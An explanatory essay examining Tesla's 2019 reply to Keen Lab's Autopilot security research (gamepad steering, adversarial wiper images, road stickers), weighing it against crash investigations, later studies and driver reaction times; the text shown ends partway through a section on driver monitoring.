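# Tesla's response to Tencent Keen Security Lab's 2019 Autopilot research

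## What Keen Lab showed, and whether the steering flaw was already patched

On 29 March 2019, Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese internet company Tencent, published three ways of interfering with a Tesla Model S. The researchers steered the car with a video-game controller, started its wipers on a dry windshield by putting a picture in front of it, and used small stickers on the road to lead the car into the oncoming lane. Tesla replied that it had already fixed the flaw that let the controller steer the car. It dismissed the other two findings as unrealistic, mainly because drivers can take back control at any time and should be ready to.

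All three demonstrations involved Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. In early 2019 Autopilot could keep the car centred in its lane, adjust its speed to the traffic, park, and change lanes once the driver had confirmed the move. It is a Level 2 system on the car industry's scale of automation, which means the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise at all times and remains responsible. Autopilot's Autosteer feature detects lane markings and keeps the car between them. A dedicated computer runs these functions, taking in the camera pictures and sending commands to the steering.

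Tencent Keen Security Lab (Keen Lab) had hacked Tesla's cars before its 2019 research. In *Car Hacking Research* (2016), it announced that it had taken remote control of an unmodified Model S, both parked and moving. Tesla sent out an over-the-air fix ten days after receiving the details, according to the lab's later white paper, *Free Fall Hacking Tesla From Wireless To CAN Bus*. The lab broke in again in 2017. In *Over-the-Air* (2018), presented at the Black Hat security conference that August, Liu, Zhang and colleagues described getting into the Autopilot computer itself. To their knowledge, no one had presented such an attack before. Throughout, the lab reported flaws to Tesla before making them public.

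### Three demonstrations on one car

Tencent Keen Security Lab published its technical account in *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019). The test car was a Model S 75 running software version 2018.6.1. Judging by its number, that version dates from early 2018, so it was about a year old when the paper came out.

For the steering demonstration the researchers first needed root access to the Autopilot computer, meaning full control over its software. With that they could replace the steering angle in the commands that the computer sends to the power steering. They connected a gamepad to a mobile device by Bluetooth, and the Autopilot computer fetched the gamepad's instructions from that device over Wi-Fi or the mobile network. Tesla had built several safeguards against forged steering commands into the car's internal network, and the team had to work around them. How much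 control it then had depended on what the car was doing:

- With the car parked, the team could turn the steering without limit.
- Just after a shift from reverse to drive, it could steer at speeds up to about 8 km/h, apparently because the Autopilot computer treated the car as parking itself.
- At high speed under adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the vehicle ahead, it could again steer without limit.
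- Outside cruise control, the researchers wrote only that the wheel could be "compromised by one chance". This might mean that the attack worked some of the time, or that it worked once.

Tencent Keen Security Lab described the result more broadly in its announcement, a web post with the same title as the paper, saying that the lab could steer the car "even when the Autopilot system is not activated by the driver". The paper supports this for a parked or slowly moving car, but the only support for the claim at driving speed with cruise control off is that one unclear line.

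Conventional automatic wipers use an optical sensor to detect water on the glass. Tesla instead used a neural network that takes pictures from a wide-angle camera and produces a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the windshield is to be wet. In its wiper demonstration, Keen Lab attacked this network with adversarial examples, which are inputs made to cause a neural network to give a wrong output. It began by feeding altered pictures directly into the Autopilot computer and searching for noise that raised the score. One picture's score rose from 0.0113 to 0.8204, far above the team's example threshold of about 0.25, although a person could hardly see the difference.

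Nobody can alter every pixel of a real street, so the team next put a television screen in front of the car and used the car itself to test candidate images. Random speckle barely raised the score, perhaps because the camera could not resolve it. The kind of texture that graphics programmers use to imitate water or stone worked much better and turned on the wipers. The researchers suggested that an attacker could put such a screen at the roadside or in the back window of the car ahead, where Chinese taxis often carry advertisements.

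The researchers first tried to stop the car from detecting a lane line, and succeeded by placing patches around the left-hand line on a real road. But even the smallest patches that worked were so conspicuous that the team thought a driver would almost certainly notice them. The team concluded that Tesla's lane recognition was robust in ordinary conditions, and guessed that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered lines.

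The researchers also tested whether a network that is good at finding lanes in poor markings might find one where there is none. When they drew three tiny squares into a camera image, the network detected a lane with high confidence. For the physical fake-lane demonstration, they stuck a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection and drove towards them with Autosteer on. The car mistook the stickers for the continuation of its right-hand line and ignored the real left-hand line across the intersection. Halfway across, it mistook that left-hand line for its right-hand one and drove into the oncoming lane. The test took place on a closed road, according to GearBrain's *Hackers trick Tesla Autopilot to swerve into opposite lane using white stickers*. In their paper, the researchers reported neither the car's speed nor how often the trick worked.

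The wiper and sticker demonstrations did not require root access to the target car, a point Keen Lab stressed by writing "NOT" in capitals. The researchers used their own access to the Autopilot computer to study the networks and design the attacks, but someone could lay the same stickers at the same kind of intersection without touching the car's software. A security update that keeps intruders out therefore does not prevent the sticker attack.

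Several press reports missed this distinction. ZDNet's *Hackers reveal how to trick a Tesla into steering towards oncoming traffic* (2019) said the car entered the wrong lane "remotely through root control and a few stickers", which merges two separate experiments. CyberScoop's *'Small stickers' were enough to trick a Tesla's autopilot* opened by saying that a firmware vulnerability let outsiders push the car into the opposite lane. A reader of either could easily have concluded that Tesla had patched the sticker problem. GearBrain correctly reported that the stickers worked without any hacking of the car's computer.

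### Which update closed the hole

Keen Lab's announcement included Tesla's response on the steering. Tesla said it had fixed the "primary vulnerability" with "a robust security update in 2017" and then released "another comprehensive security update in 2018", both before the lab reported the research. Tesla also said it had never seen a customer affected by any of it.

The 2017 update cannot have closed the hole in the car that Keen Lab tested. According to the slides for the lab's 2018 talk, *How we Remotely Compromised the Gateway, BCM, and Autopilot ECUs*, an earlier root flaw in the Autopilot computer existed for less than a month and was fixed in mid-2017. This fits the lab's *New Car Hacking Research* (2017), which reported that Tesla had sent out patches in July of that year and urged owners to make sure they had version 17.26.0 or later. But the car in the 2019 paper ran 2018.6.1,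 which is newer than the 2017 patches, and the researchers still got root access. The paper's appendix states that their flaw worked in 2018.6.1 and that Tesla fixed it in release 2018.24.

So it was the 2018 update that mattered for this car, assuming that 2018.24 is the one Tesla meant. Tesla gave no version numbers.

Tesla's mention of 2017 is loose but fair if by "primary vulnerability" it meant the whole chain needed for a remote attack on the steering. Such an attack requires a route from the internet into the car and then a further step into the Autopilot computer. The complete route that Keen Lab summarised in the 2019 paper came from its 2018 talk and was against version 17.17.4. Tesla broke that chain in 2017. For 2018.6.1, the appendix covers only the flaw that gave root access to the Autopilot computer. Tesla did not fix that flaw, the one Keen Lab demonstrated, until 2018.

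The release date of 2018.24 is easy to establish. A Tesla spokesperson told Tsui (2018), for *Tesla's Model 3 Gets Summon Feature*, that the update began reaching owners of the Model 3, Tesla's smaller sedan, on 20 June 2018. Electrek (2018) reported in the same week that Tesla was pushing it to the Model S and Model X too, gradually, as was usual. By 26 June an owner had already posted a video of one of its new features, which Tesla Motors Club's *Watch a Demo of the Model 3 Summon Feature* (2018) passed on. Tesla had therefore started distributing the fix about nine months before Keen Lab published. (MIT Technology Review's *Hackers trick Tesla's Autopilot into veering towards oncoming traffic* placed it in Tesla's "most recent software update", which does not fit these dates.)

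Neither Keen Lab nor Tesla published the date when Keen Lab reported the research to Tesla, so the claim that both updates came before that relies on Tesla's word. Keen Lab did print the claim on its own site without disputing it, which makes it somewhat more credible.

Tesla's claim may also be true but incomplete. Keen Lab described the 2019 work as building on "previously shared vulnerabilities", and in the Chinese version of the announcement it wrote that it had used a "known vulnerability" to take control of Autopilot on 2018.6.1. 李 (2019) wrote in *腾讯科恩首次发布量产特斯拉安全研究结果*, a Chinese trade report based on information from the lab, that Keen Lab itself had found and reported the flaw. If so, the lab may have told Tesla about the flaw before June 2018, Tesla may have fixed it for that reason, and the gamepad research that followed may have reached Tesla only later. Tesla's statement that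 the updates preceded the report of "this research" is equally compatible with that sequence and with Tesla having found the flaw alone. The difference affects who deserves credit for the fix, but it hardly matters to owners, since the fix came well before publication either way.

Nothing Keen Lab published contradicts Tesla's statement that no customer had been affected by such an attack. Tesla did not explain how it would have recognised one, so "never seen" is accurate but weaker than "never happened". The statement was probably true, since the attack took a skilled team a long time and there is no sign that anyone else had managed it.

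### Praise, and no bounty

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, praised the research on 1 April, tweeting "Solid work by Keen, as usual", as The Register's *FYI* (2019) reported. Tesla had put the lab in its hall of fame for security researchers in 2016 and 2017, according to FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*.

The company also runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, with awards at the time of up to $15,000. Normile (2019), in *The Week in Tesla News*, reproduced the longer statement that Tesla gave the press. In it, Tesla said that it had set up the bounty in 2014 to get "this exact type of feedback" and that it appreciated the group's work, but that the report "isn't eligible for an award". Tesla gave no reason. Earlier in the statement, it treated the steering flaw as already fixed and everything else as the product of an artificially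 altered environment. These are the obvious possible reasons, but Tesla did not connect either to the decision. It also credited the researchers with an extraordinary amount of time, effort and skill, so the refusal is poor evidence that Tesla thought little of the work.

### What the patch leaves open

The patch stops an attacker from using the same route into a car running software version 2018.24 or later. The evidence for this comes from Keen Lab, which found the route.

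Tesla has a good record of fixing security flaws quickly, but researchers have found new ones often enough that it is hard to believe update 2018.24 removed the last of them. Keen Lab got into Tesla's cars in 2016. Tesla responded by adding code signing, a check that new software really comes from the manufacturer, and the lab got past that in 2017. After Tesla's mid-2017 fix, the lab still had root access to the Autopilot computer on version 2018.6.1. CyberScoop noted that in March 2019, the month of the paper, two other researchers won $35,000 for hacking the browser in a Tesla. Hacking the browser is far from controlling the steering, but Keen Lab's earlier attack began there.

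The gamepad result matters even after the flaw behind it is fixed, because it showed how much authority the Autopilot computer has over the steering. Once the researchers had root access to the computer, they found that it had a great deal, including in some situations where the driver had not switched Autopilot on. Tesla could have reduced that authority, for instance by having the power steering block the computer's commands whenever Autopilot is off. It did not say whether either update reduced it.

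Keen Lab did not report testing whether a driver holding the wheel could overpower the gamepad. Boing Boing (2019) wrote that the researchers' app overrode "the actual steering wheel", a claim that goes beyond the paper. Whether a driver could overpower the gamepad would depend on which part of the car gives the driver priority. If the power steering limits how hard it will turn against a human hand, a driver could prevail even if the Autopilot computer were compromised, but if that computer's software decides when to yield, an intruder with root access might be able to disable that function. Tesla did not claim that a driver could override the gamepad. It answered the gamepad finding by citing its patches, and used the argument about driver override only for the wiper and sticker findings.

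## Tesla's case: staged conditions and a driver who can override

Tesla did not dispute that a picture could start the wipers or that stickers could lead the car into the oncoming lane, but it said neither finding mattered on real roads. It worded its replies to Keen Lab and the press slightly differently.

In the response that Tencent Keen Security Lab published, Tesla described the sticker test as a change to the physical environment, such as "placing tape on the road or altering lane lines". Tesla called this "not a real-world concern given that a driver can easily override Autopilot". It wrote that the driver could do so at any time with the steering wheel or brakes, and should always be prepared to. In its statement to CyberScoop, Tesla wrote "not a realistic concern" instead, but it gave the same reasons, so the difference in wording probably means little.

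Tesla's press statement covered the wipers and the steering in a single sentence, as if the same answer applied to both. But a driver whose wipers start on a dry day can turn them off at any time, while a driver heading into oncoming traffic has to act at once. Tesla's argument requires both that a driver can easily override Autopilot and that the driver should be ready to do so. MIT Technology Review, relaying what Tesla had told Forbes, quoted only the first claim.

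### The wipers

Tesla pointed out that Keen Lab had put a television directly in front of the windshield. It wrote that drivers would not face that situation, "nor is it a safety or security issue". It added that its owner's manual described the automatic wiper setting as in beta (still being tested) and that owners could always use the manual setting.

Keen Lab had already answered the first point in its paper, where it proposed putting a screen at the roadside or in the back of a taxi. But it reported no test with a screen in either place, and some of its results give reason to doubt the proposal. The wiper network scores the whole image, because raindrops can land anywhere on the glass. When the researchers confined their digital noise to one patch of the image, the score fell, though it stayed above the threshold. The wide-angle lens also makes a screen fill much less of the image, even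 when the screen is directly in front of the car. A billboard across the road would fill even less. A taxi waiting just ahead at a red light comes closest to what the lab tried.

Roadside screens can fool other parts of a Tesla. In 2020, researchers at Israel's Ben Gurion University inserted a stop sign into the video on a television-sized billboard beside a small road. Ben Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a reprinted WIRED article, reports that 0.42 seconds was long enough to trick the car reliably. This makes Tesla's remark about situations drivers would not face seem hasty, although it does not show that the wipers would respond to such a screen.

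Keen Lab also noted that conventional rain sensors do not have this weakness. They measure how much light the windshield reflects back to the sensor, and a picture that looks like water does not change that amount. This is a fair criticism of Tesla's choice to replace a simple sensor with a neural network, and Tesla did not answer it.

Still, the attack could do very little harm. If the roadside version worked perfectly, the wipers would sweep a dry windshield until the driver switched them off, which could startle or distract someone. Wipers that stayed off in heavy rain would be more serious, but Keen Lab did not report causing that. Tesla was right, or nearly so, that this is not a safety issue, and its best reason was that drivers can control the wipers manually. The beta label does not support Tesla's case, since a dangerous fault would be just as dangerous in a feature still being tested.

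### The stickers

Written out in steps, Tesla's argument about the stickers is this:

1. The car goes wrong only because someone has altered the road.
2. A driver can easily override Autopilot at any time.
3. A driver should be prepared to do so at all times.
4. Therefore the stickers are not a real-world concern.

In the version for Keen Lab, Tesla uses the words "given that" to base its conclusion solely on the driver's ability to override Autopilot. It mentions the altered road only to describe the test. If the argument about the driver holds, it applies to any misreading of the road, whether or not someone caused it on purpose.

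The best case for Tesla is that the designers of a Level 2 system expect it to make mistakes and rely on the driver to catch them, so a demonstration that Autosteer can make a mistake does not by itself show that the design has failed. Tesla also warned owners, in a May 2019 edition of its *Model S Owner's Manual*, that Autosteer was particularly unlikely to work as intended where it could not read the lane markings accurately. Its examples included old markings that were still visible, lanes that branch or merge, and pavement seams "or other high-contrast lines". A row of white stickers is similar. Tesla advised owners to "always drive attentively and be prepared to take immediate action".

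Tesla stated this view more fully three years later. In February 2022, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Ed Markey wrote to Elon Musk with concerns about Autopilot and Tesla's more capable driver-assistance product, now called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Carrier Management (2022) reported the reply, dated 4 March, from Rohan Patel, then Tesla's senior director of public policy. Patel wrote that both systems "require the constant monitoring and attention of the driver" and could perform "some but not all of the Dynamic Driving Tasks" (the moment-to-moment work of driving) that a person can.

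Patel also claimed that the features help customers drive more safely than the average American driver. This gives Tesla another argument, which it did not use in 2019. If drivers using Autopilot have fewer crashes overall, a weakness that hardly anyone exploits could be acceptable. But Tesla cannot show that they have fewer crashes by pointing to what it requires of drivers.

Enrique Dans, a professor of information systems at IE Business School, defended Tesla on different grounds. He told FreightWaves that Keen Lab had found no software bug or hardware limitation. The lab had deliberately modified a road, which he called "more akin to a booby trap", and he thought setting a proper limit for interventions of this type would be extremely difficult. The comparison holds as far as intent goes. Someone willing to sabotage a road can also steal a stop sign or pour oil on a bend, and nobody would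 blame the resulting crash on a defect in the car.

The comparison with oil on a bend is weaker on how the trap works. Oil endangers every car that passes, but a human driver would hardly have followed Keen Lab's stickers into the oncoming lane. The stickers worked because of how Autosteer reads a road. The researchers found that the car based its driving decision only on the lane markings it saw. It is also not so hard to set a limit in this case. Keen Lab suggested that a car should ignore a lane if it knows that the lane leads into oncoming traffic. Dans did allow that the findings might merit some action from Tesla.

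Practical obstacles favour Tesla as well. Keen Lab itself had judged the lane recognition robust and found no unobtrusive way to erase a lane line. An attacker who wants to add a false line instead has to work in the middle of a road. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, pointed out that putting stickers on public traffic lanes is illegal, and highly difficult in practice unless the attacker can pass the work off as legitimate. (They went on to propose posing as road workers.)

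Nobody was known to have carried out such an attack, either. Security Affairs quoted the Ben Gurion researchers as writing in 2020 that attacks on driver-assistance systems had not yet been seen in the wild because attackers risk exposing their identity. TechRadar's *Smart cars could be hijacked via AI hacking* reported a similar view from the security company McAfee. Investigators could conceivably mistake sabotage for an ordinary accident, but it would be surprising if many such cases had gone unnoticed.

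### Was the test outside Autosteer's design conditions?

Tesla could also have objected that Keen Lab tested Autosteer on an unsuitable road, but it did not. Sato and colleagues noted that Keen Lab had placed its stickers on a stretch of road without lane lines, while lane-centring systems are designed for roads that have them. Tesla's 2017 Model S manual supports a broader objection, that Keen Lab tested Autosteer where Tesla had told drivers not to use it. According to the manual, Autosteer was for use "only on highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver", which hardly describes an ordinary intersection with oncoming traffic.

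Tesla's objection would be stronger if Autosteer had switched off at the intersection, but it stayed on. Tesla explains in an undated online manual that Autosteer may cap the car's speed when drivers use it on residential roads or roads without a centre divider, so the company knows that people will use it there. Lane lines routinely stop at intersections, so a car in Autosteer on those roads will repeatedly encounter the kind of gap that Keen Lab exploited. The manual may help Tesla in an argument about whether a driver misused the system, but it does little to show that drivers won't face this situation.

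### The same answer to later researchers

Tesla kept to its position when new findings arrived. The closest test came from Keen Lab, working with academics in Hong Kong and the United States. In *Too Good to Be Safe* (2021), Jing, Tang and colleagues again used stickers to lead a Model S into the oncoming lane, at what they called a "commonly-seen" kind of crossroads. They sent Tesla videos and details of their method. Tesla confirmed that the attack could change the car's behaviour in Autosteer, and emphasised that the driver should still pay full attention. It did not mention any plan to fix the weakness.

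That reply is more forthcoming than the one from 2019, since Tesla confirmed the effect outright, but it still puts the burden on the driver. It does not prove that Tesla left the weakness unfixed, because Jing and colleagues used the same car model and software version (2018.6.1) as the original paper, and later versions may have behaved differently. Tesla did not tell them so, though that would have been an easy and more reassuring answer.

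Another company gave much the same defence when McAfee disclosed a road-sign trick in autumn 2019. McAfee had stuck about two inches of black tape across the middle of the 3 on a 35 mph speed-limit sign. Cameras made by the supplier Mobileye in two 2016 Teslas read the sign as 85. When the driver switched on cruise control in a particular way, the car began to speed up, and the driver braked well before it reached 85 mph.

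McAfee told Tesla about the problem on 27 September and Mobileye on 3 October. Both companies were interested and grateful, but neither expressed any plan to address it on the existing equipment. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) went further, reporting that Tesla had said it would not fix that generation of hardware.

Tesla made no public comment, and Mobileye defended the system instead. Beene (2020) reported in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* that Mobileye said the system was meant to assist a human driver, not to support autonomous driving, which is essentially what Tesla had told Keen Lab. Mobileye added that the altered sign could fool human drivers too. It might at a glance, but a person who misread the number would usually know that 85 mph was absurd for the road. Tesla could not have made this argument about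 the stickers, because no one would expect them to fool a human.

Relying on the driver makes more sense for the speed sign than for the stickers, because a car takes time to accelerate from 35 to 85 mph and the driver can feel it. Steve Povolny, McAfee's head of advanced threat research, told Beene it was "quite improbable" that attackers would try this before cars were truly autonomous. His view is close to Tesla's judgement of the stickers, and he had no reason to play the finding down.

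Mobileye told McAfee that newer versions of its camera dealt with the problem, and McAfee's limited test of a 2020 car supported this. Mobileye had therefore improved the camera even though it held the driver responsible. Tesla had moved to its own camera system by then, and its newest cars did not appear to read speed signs at all, so it had less to fix in the tape case. Tesla had no such excuse for the stickers, because Autosteer was its own product.

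### What drivers should do and what they do

Tesla argues that the stickers are not a real-world concern because a driver can override Autopilot and should be ready to do so. This is enough to state the driver's duty, but it is a reason to expect no crash only if drivers really are watching and ready.

Tesla told the Ben Gurion researchers by email that Autopilot was "intended for use only with a fully attentive driver", one with hands on the wheel who was prepared to take over at any time. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, replied that many drivers take the name literally, let the car drive itself and "do not keep 100 percent attention on the road". He said the threat therefore needed a remedy regardless of Tesla's warnings.

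## Does it take an attacker, and can an attentive driver react in time?

Tesla's argument assumes that the car goes wrong only because someone has altered the road. Critics replied that strange markings are common on ordinary roads. Schrader (2019), in *You Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot by Placing Small Stickers on the Ground*, wrote that anyone who had recently driven through a construction zone could confirm this. Schrader also suggested that Autosteer follows false lines because Tesla trained it to accept broken ones. If so, the stickers exposed a weakness in how Autosteer reads any road.

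Roadworks had probably already caused one such crash. Fortune (2017) described a video in which a Tesla drove into a wall after workers had shifted the lanes. The workers had barely obscured the old centre stripe and marked the new lane with much less obvious reflectors, and the car kept following the old stripe. A leftover stripe is about the closest that ordinary roadworks come to a misleading sticker, but the car reportedly had the first generation of Autopilot, so the crash is weak evidence about the software that Keen Lab tested.

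### The Mountain View crash

In a better-documented case a year before Keen Lab published, a Model X using Autopilot crashed on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018, killing its driver, Walter Huang. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, spent two years on the case.

At the site, an exit lane splits off to the left of the through lanes. A paved wedge called a gore separates them and widens until it meets the end of a concrete barrier. Huang was in the lane just to the right of the gore. The lines there were fairly worn, according to 4brad's *NTSB report on Tesla Autopilot Silicon Valley Fatality is out*, a 2020 post by Brad Templeton, who often drove the same lane in a Tesla. The left-hand line of Huang's lane, which becomes the right-hand edge of the gore, mattered most. Street images from 2016 already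 showed the lines fading.

Wagman (2020), in *Tesla crash*, gave the NTSB's account of the last seconds, which it took from the car's own data:

- 5.9 seconds before impact, about 560 feet (170 metres) from the barrier, Autosteer began to steer left towards the gore.
- At about 5 seconds, it lost its lane lines and started following lines to the left.
- At 3.9 seconds, the car no longer detected the vehicle it had been following, and it sped up from 62 mph towards the 75 mph that Huang had set.
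- At about 3.5 seconds, Autosteer found a right-hand line again, with high confidence. The car was by then near the middle of the gore, tracking its two edges as if they were a lane.

The car hit the barrier's damaged crash cushion at about 71 mph. It had steered wrongly for almost six seconds without giving a collision warning or braking, and Huang, who was probably distracted by a phone game, did not respond. (The NTSB's preliminary report had put the start of the steering at seven seconds, as IIHS's *Fatal Tesla crash highlights risk of partial automation* shows.)

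In Keen Lab's fake-lane demonstration, the car ended up in the oncoming lane because it mistook its left lane line for its right one. Templeton's reconstruction of the Mountain View crash includes the same mistake, although nobody had put anything on the road there. He thought that Autosteer had missed the worn line on Huang's left, picked up the far edge of the gore instead, and then, once the worn line became clearer, accepted it as the right edge of a new lane.

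Huang's family told investigators that before the crash the car had often steered towards the gore at that spot, forcing him to take over, according to *Why did a Tesla veer left before a fatal crash?* (Wagman, 2020). The car's data supported their account. On 27 February, with Autopilot on and hands detected on the wheel, Autosteer turned towards the gore, and a correction followed two seconds later.

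In Tesla's favor, its owners had driven that stretch with Autopilot engaged roughly 85,000 times since 2015 without any accident that the company knew of, KTVU's *Tesla points finger at missing highway barrier on U.S. Highway 101* reported. This is decent evidence that crashes there were rare, but not that the steering error was rare, because every time Huang caught the car and drove on, the trip counted as one without an accident. The figure also covers the whole stretch of highway, and many of those cars must have been in other lanes.

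The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* attributes the steering to "system limitations". Autosteer can therefore follow the wrong lines on a road that nobody has tampered with, which refutes the general claim that it takes an attacker. Tesla more or less concedes this in its manual, which also warns about "excessively worn" lane markings, as SlashGear's *This Tesla Autopilot Limitation Has Drivers Worried* noted.

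But the Mountain View crash does not show that a few stray marks would send a Tesla into oncoming traffic. The suspected trigger was a line too faint to see, while Keen Lab found Autosteer hard to fool by hiding lines and easy to fool by adding them. The researchers also chose where to put their stickers, and stray marks will seldom line up so well. Even the role of the faded paint is uncertain. NTSB staff could not say exactly why the car steered left, but thought the likely cause was a combination of worn lines, bright sunshine and the vehicle ahead. By the NTSB's timings, the car began to steer left almost a second before it stopped detecting the lane lines, which is hard to explain by faded paint alone.

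One later result suggests that accidental triggers should be uncommon where the real markings are good. As a comparison for their own attack, Sato and colleagues drew false lane lines on roads that already had real ones. The shortest lines, 12 metres long, fooled OpenPilot in only 2.5% of cases, although lines three times as long did so in about half. OpenPilot is an open-source Level 2 system that owners can add to many cars, so the percentages may not apply to Tesla. The risk is probably greatest where the real lines are missing or worn, such as at intersections and neglected exits.

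### Could the car have known better?

Tencent Keen Security Lab suggested that a car should ignore a lane that leads into oncoming traffic. This check on the lane detector's output would work as well against worn paint as against sabotage, and it does not require a network that nobody can fool.

Templeton made a similar suggestion for Mountain View. A detailed map would have shown that the car's lane went straight on and that a concrete barrier stood at the end of the gore. He acknowledged that road crews repaint lines, so a car cannot rely on an old map alone, but a mismatch between map and camera is a reason for caution. He still expected most of the blame to fall on Huang, who knew about the problem at that exit, but he thought driver-assistance systems have to cope with fading lines because lines will always fade.

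Tesla made changes after the crash. According to Wagman, update 2018.10.4 improved the recognition of faded markings. Update 2018.23 alerted drivers sooner if the car detected an unusual lane line but could not detect their hands, and it added hard braking when the car approached the end of the drivable space. Keen Lab's test car ran 2018.6.1, which is older than both. The updates may have made the sticker attack harder, though the new braking would probably not have helped much, since an empty oncoming lane looks like drivable space.

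In *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla’s Autopilot*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2019) called this kind of attack machine learning's big problem and thought solving it was "a lot harder than many believe". He gave no argument in that short post, but Sato and colleagues later produced some evidence for his view. They tried five existing defences that alter the camera image before the network processes it. Whenever a defence left normal driving unharmed, the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

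Researchers were still finding similar weaknesses in cars on sale years later. UC Irvine (2025) announced a study of traffic-sign recognition in consumer vehicles, in which low-cost attacks hid real signs from some cars and made others detect signs that didn't exist. The possible results included speeding and unintended emergency braking. The study covered only signs, so we can't infer from it how a current Tesla would respond to stickers on the road.

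Schneier may well be right that making the network itself robust is hard. That difficulty is a weaker excuse for leaving out the check Keen Lab proposed, because a car can reject an absurd lane even if its maker hasn't solved adversarial examples.

### How much time the driver has

Tesla's second premise was that a driver can easily override Autopilot. The Mountain View crash supports this. In a statement quoted by Electrek (2018), Tesla said that Huang had about five seconds and 150 metres of clear view of the divider. Five seconds is plenty for someone who is watching the road. An owner who later re-created the swerve at the same exit had time to correct it. In a similar test in Chicago, the error happened closer to the barrier, and the driver, who was holding a camera, almost crashed.

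The stickers might leave less time. Small marks on a road do not look like a hazard, so a driver is unlikely to act before the car swerves, and in practice the reaction time starts when the car begins to turn. Sato and colleagues asked 100 people with driving experience to imagine that a lane-centring system was in control, and showed them pictures of the road ahead that included the researchers' altered surface. Fewer than a quarter said they would take over before the attack took effect, even with the most visible version.

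Jing and colleagues argued that a driver could not react in time. In their crossroads test, the Model S moved 5.1 metres sideways with nobody intervening. They reported a speed of around 40 km/h and a time of 0.918 seconds for the sideways shift. They compared this with reaction times of 1.20 to 1.35 seconds for unexpected events, from a review of braking research.

Tesla confirmed the swerve, but a calculation that is not in the paper casts doubt on the figure of 0.918 seconds. A car that starts out going straight ahead and moves 5.1 metres sideways in that time needs a constant sideways acceleration of 2 × 5.1 / 0.918², or 12.1 m/s². That is about 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity, more than ordinary road tyres can provide. By the end, the car would also be moving sideways at 40 km/h, its entire speed, so it would be travelling at right angles to the road.

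The number was probably calculated rather than timed. It is exactly how long a car at 40 km/h takes to move 5.1 metres sideways if it is already travelling at 30 degrees to its original course. Such a calculation leaves out the time the car needs to turn.

A more realistic assumption is 3 m/s², a firm swerve that tyres can easily manage. The whole shift then takes 1.84 seconds, so a driver who reacts within 1.35 seconds starts correcting before the car has gone the full distance. However, the car moves the first 2 metres, about its own width, in only 1.15 seconds, before a driver with a 1.35-second reaction time has responded. The car also keeps moving sideways after the driver acts. If the driver steers back as hard as the car steered away, the car drifts as far again before the sideways movement ends. At 3 m/s² and a reaction time of 1.35 seconds, the total is about 5.5 metres.

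Sato and colleagues' results are more believable, partly because the car had to move a much smaller distance for an attack to count. They simulated an attack to the left and one to the right in each of 40 short clips of real driving, half on highways and half on local roads, for a total of 80 scenarios. An attack succeeded if the car reached the edge of its lane within 2.5 seconds. From the centre of the lane, that meant moving 0.735 metres on a highway and 0.285 metres on a narrower local road. The attack succeeded in at least 97.5% of the scenarios, and successful attacks took 0.903 seconds on average or slightly less, depending on how visible the altered surface was.

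That average includes both kinds of road. If the highway cases took about the average time, the sideways acceleration was about 1.8 m/s², which is quite plausible.

The team then tested whether leaving the lane would cause a collision. In a driving simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run, from 18 starting positions in each scenario. The researchers also drove a Toyota Camry with OpenPilot at about 45 km/h past cardboard boxes standing just outside its lane. It hit them in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten without it. For this test, the researchers fed the false lane readings straight into the software instead of altering the road. The result is therefore good evidence of what the car does once its lane detection has been fooled, but not of how easily a real road surface would fool it.

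The Camry's safety systems were little help. Automatic emergency braking never came on. The collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, too late for any driver to react. The lane-departure warning did not sound because it relied on the same lane detection that the attack had fooled.

Sato and colleagues concluded that even a fully attentive driver could not prevent the damage. That conclusion depends heavily on the 2.5-second reaction time they took from a California handbook for commercial drivers. The figure is for braking and is about twice the one Jing and colleagues used. Sato and colleagues argued that braking is a fair comparison because a driver who has handed over the steering is not actively controlling the wheel. They also noted that other official sources use 3 seconds. But an attentive driver whose hands are on the wheel may feel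 it turn and resist almost at once, and neither team timed real drivers trying to do that.

How far the car strays before the driver first corrects it depends on the driver's reaction time and how sharply the car swerves. The distances below assume constant sideways acceleration. The larger ones are overestimates because a real car straightens up once it has settled into the false lane.

| Sideways acceleration | Shift after 1.35 seconds | Shift after 2.5 seconds |
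|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 0.9 m | 3.1 m |
| 1.8 m/s² | 1.6 m | 5.6 m |
| 3 m/s² | 2.7 m | 9.4 m |

Whether these distances are dangerous depends on what is next to the car. With the lane and vehicle widths that Sato and colleagues used, a car in the centre of a highway lane has to move only about 1.5 metres to touch an oncoming car of the same width in the centre of the next lane. On their narrower local road, the gap is less than 0.6 metres. A swerve at 3 m/s² covers 1.5 metres in one second, which is less than even the shorter reaction times. If the oncoming lane is empty, the car can stray well into it and the driver can still steer back. Tesla's claim that a driver can easily override Autopilot is therefore reasonable for a gentle drift or an empty road, but with a car coming the other way, a sharp swerve could cause a collision before even a driver doing everything Tesla asks had time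 to react.

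## Do drivers stay attentive, and whose job is it to make sure?

Even a gentle swerve is dangerous if the driver isn't watching the road. Tesla's third premise was that drivers should always be prepared to take over, and in 2019 its cars had one rough way to check whether they were.

### What the car can check

Power steering needs a sensor that measures steering torque, or how hard the driver is twisting the wheel. Autopilot used the same measurement to detect the driver's hands, because a hand resting on one side of the wheel applies a small turning force. According to *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions* (Bauchwitz and Cummings, 2020), a Model 3 should prompt the driver to put their hands on the wheel about every 25 seconds, and it stops if it detects no hands after three alerts.

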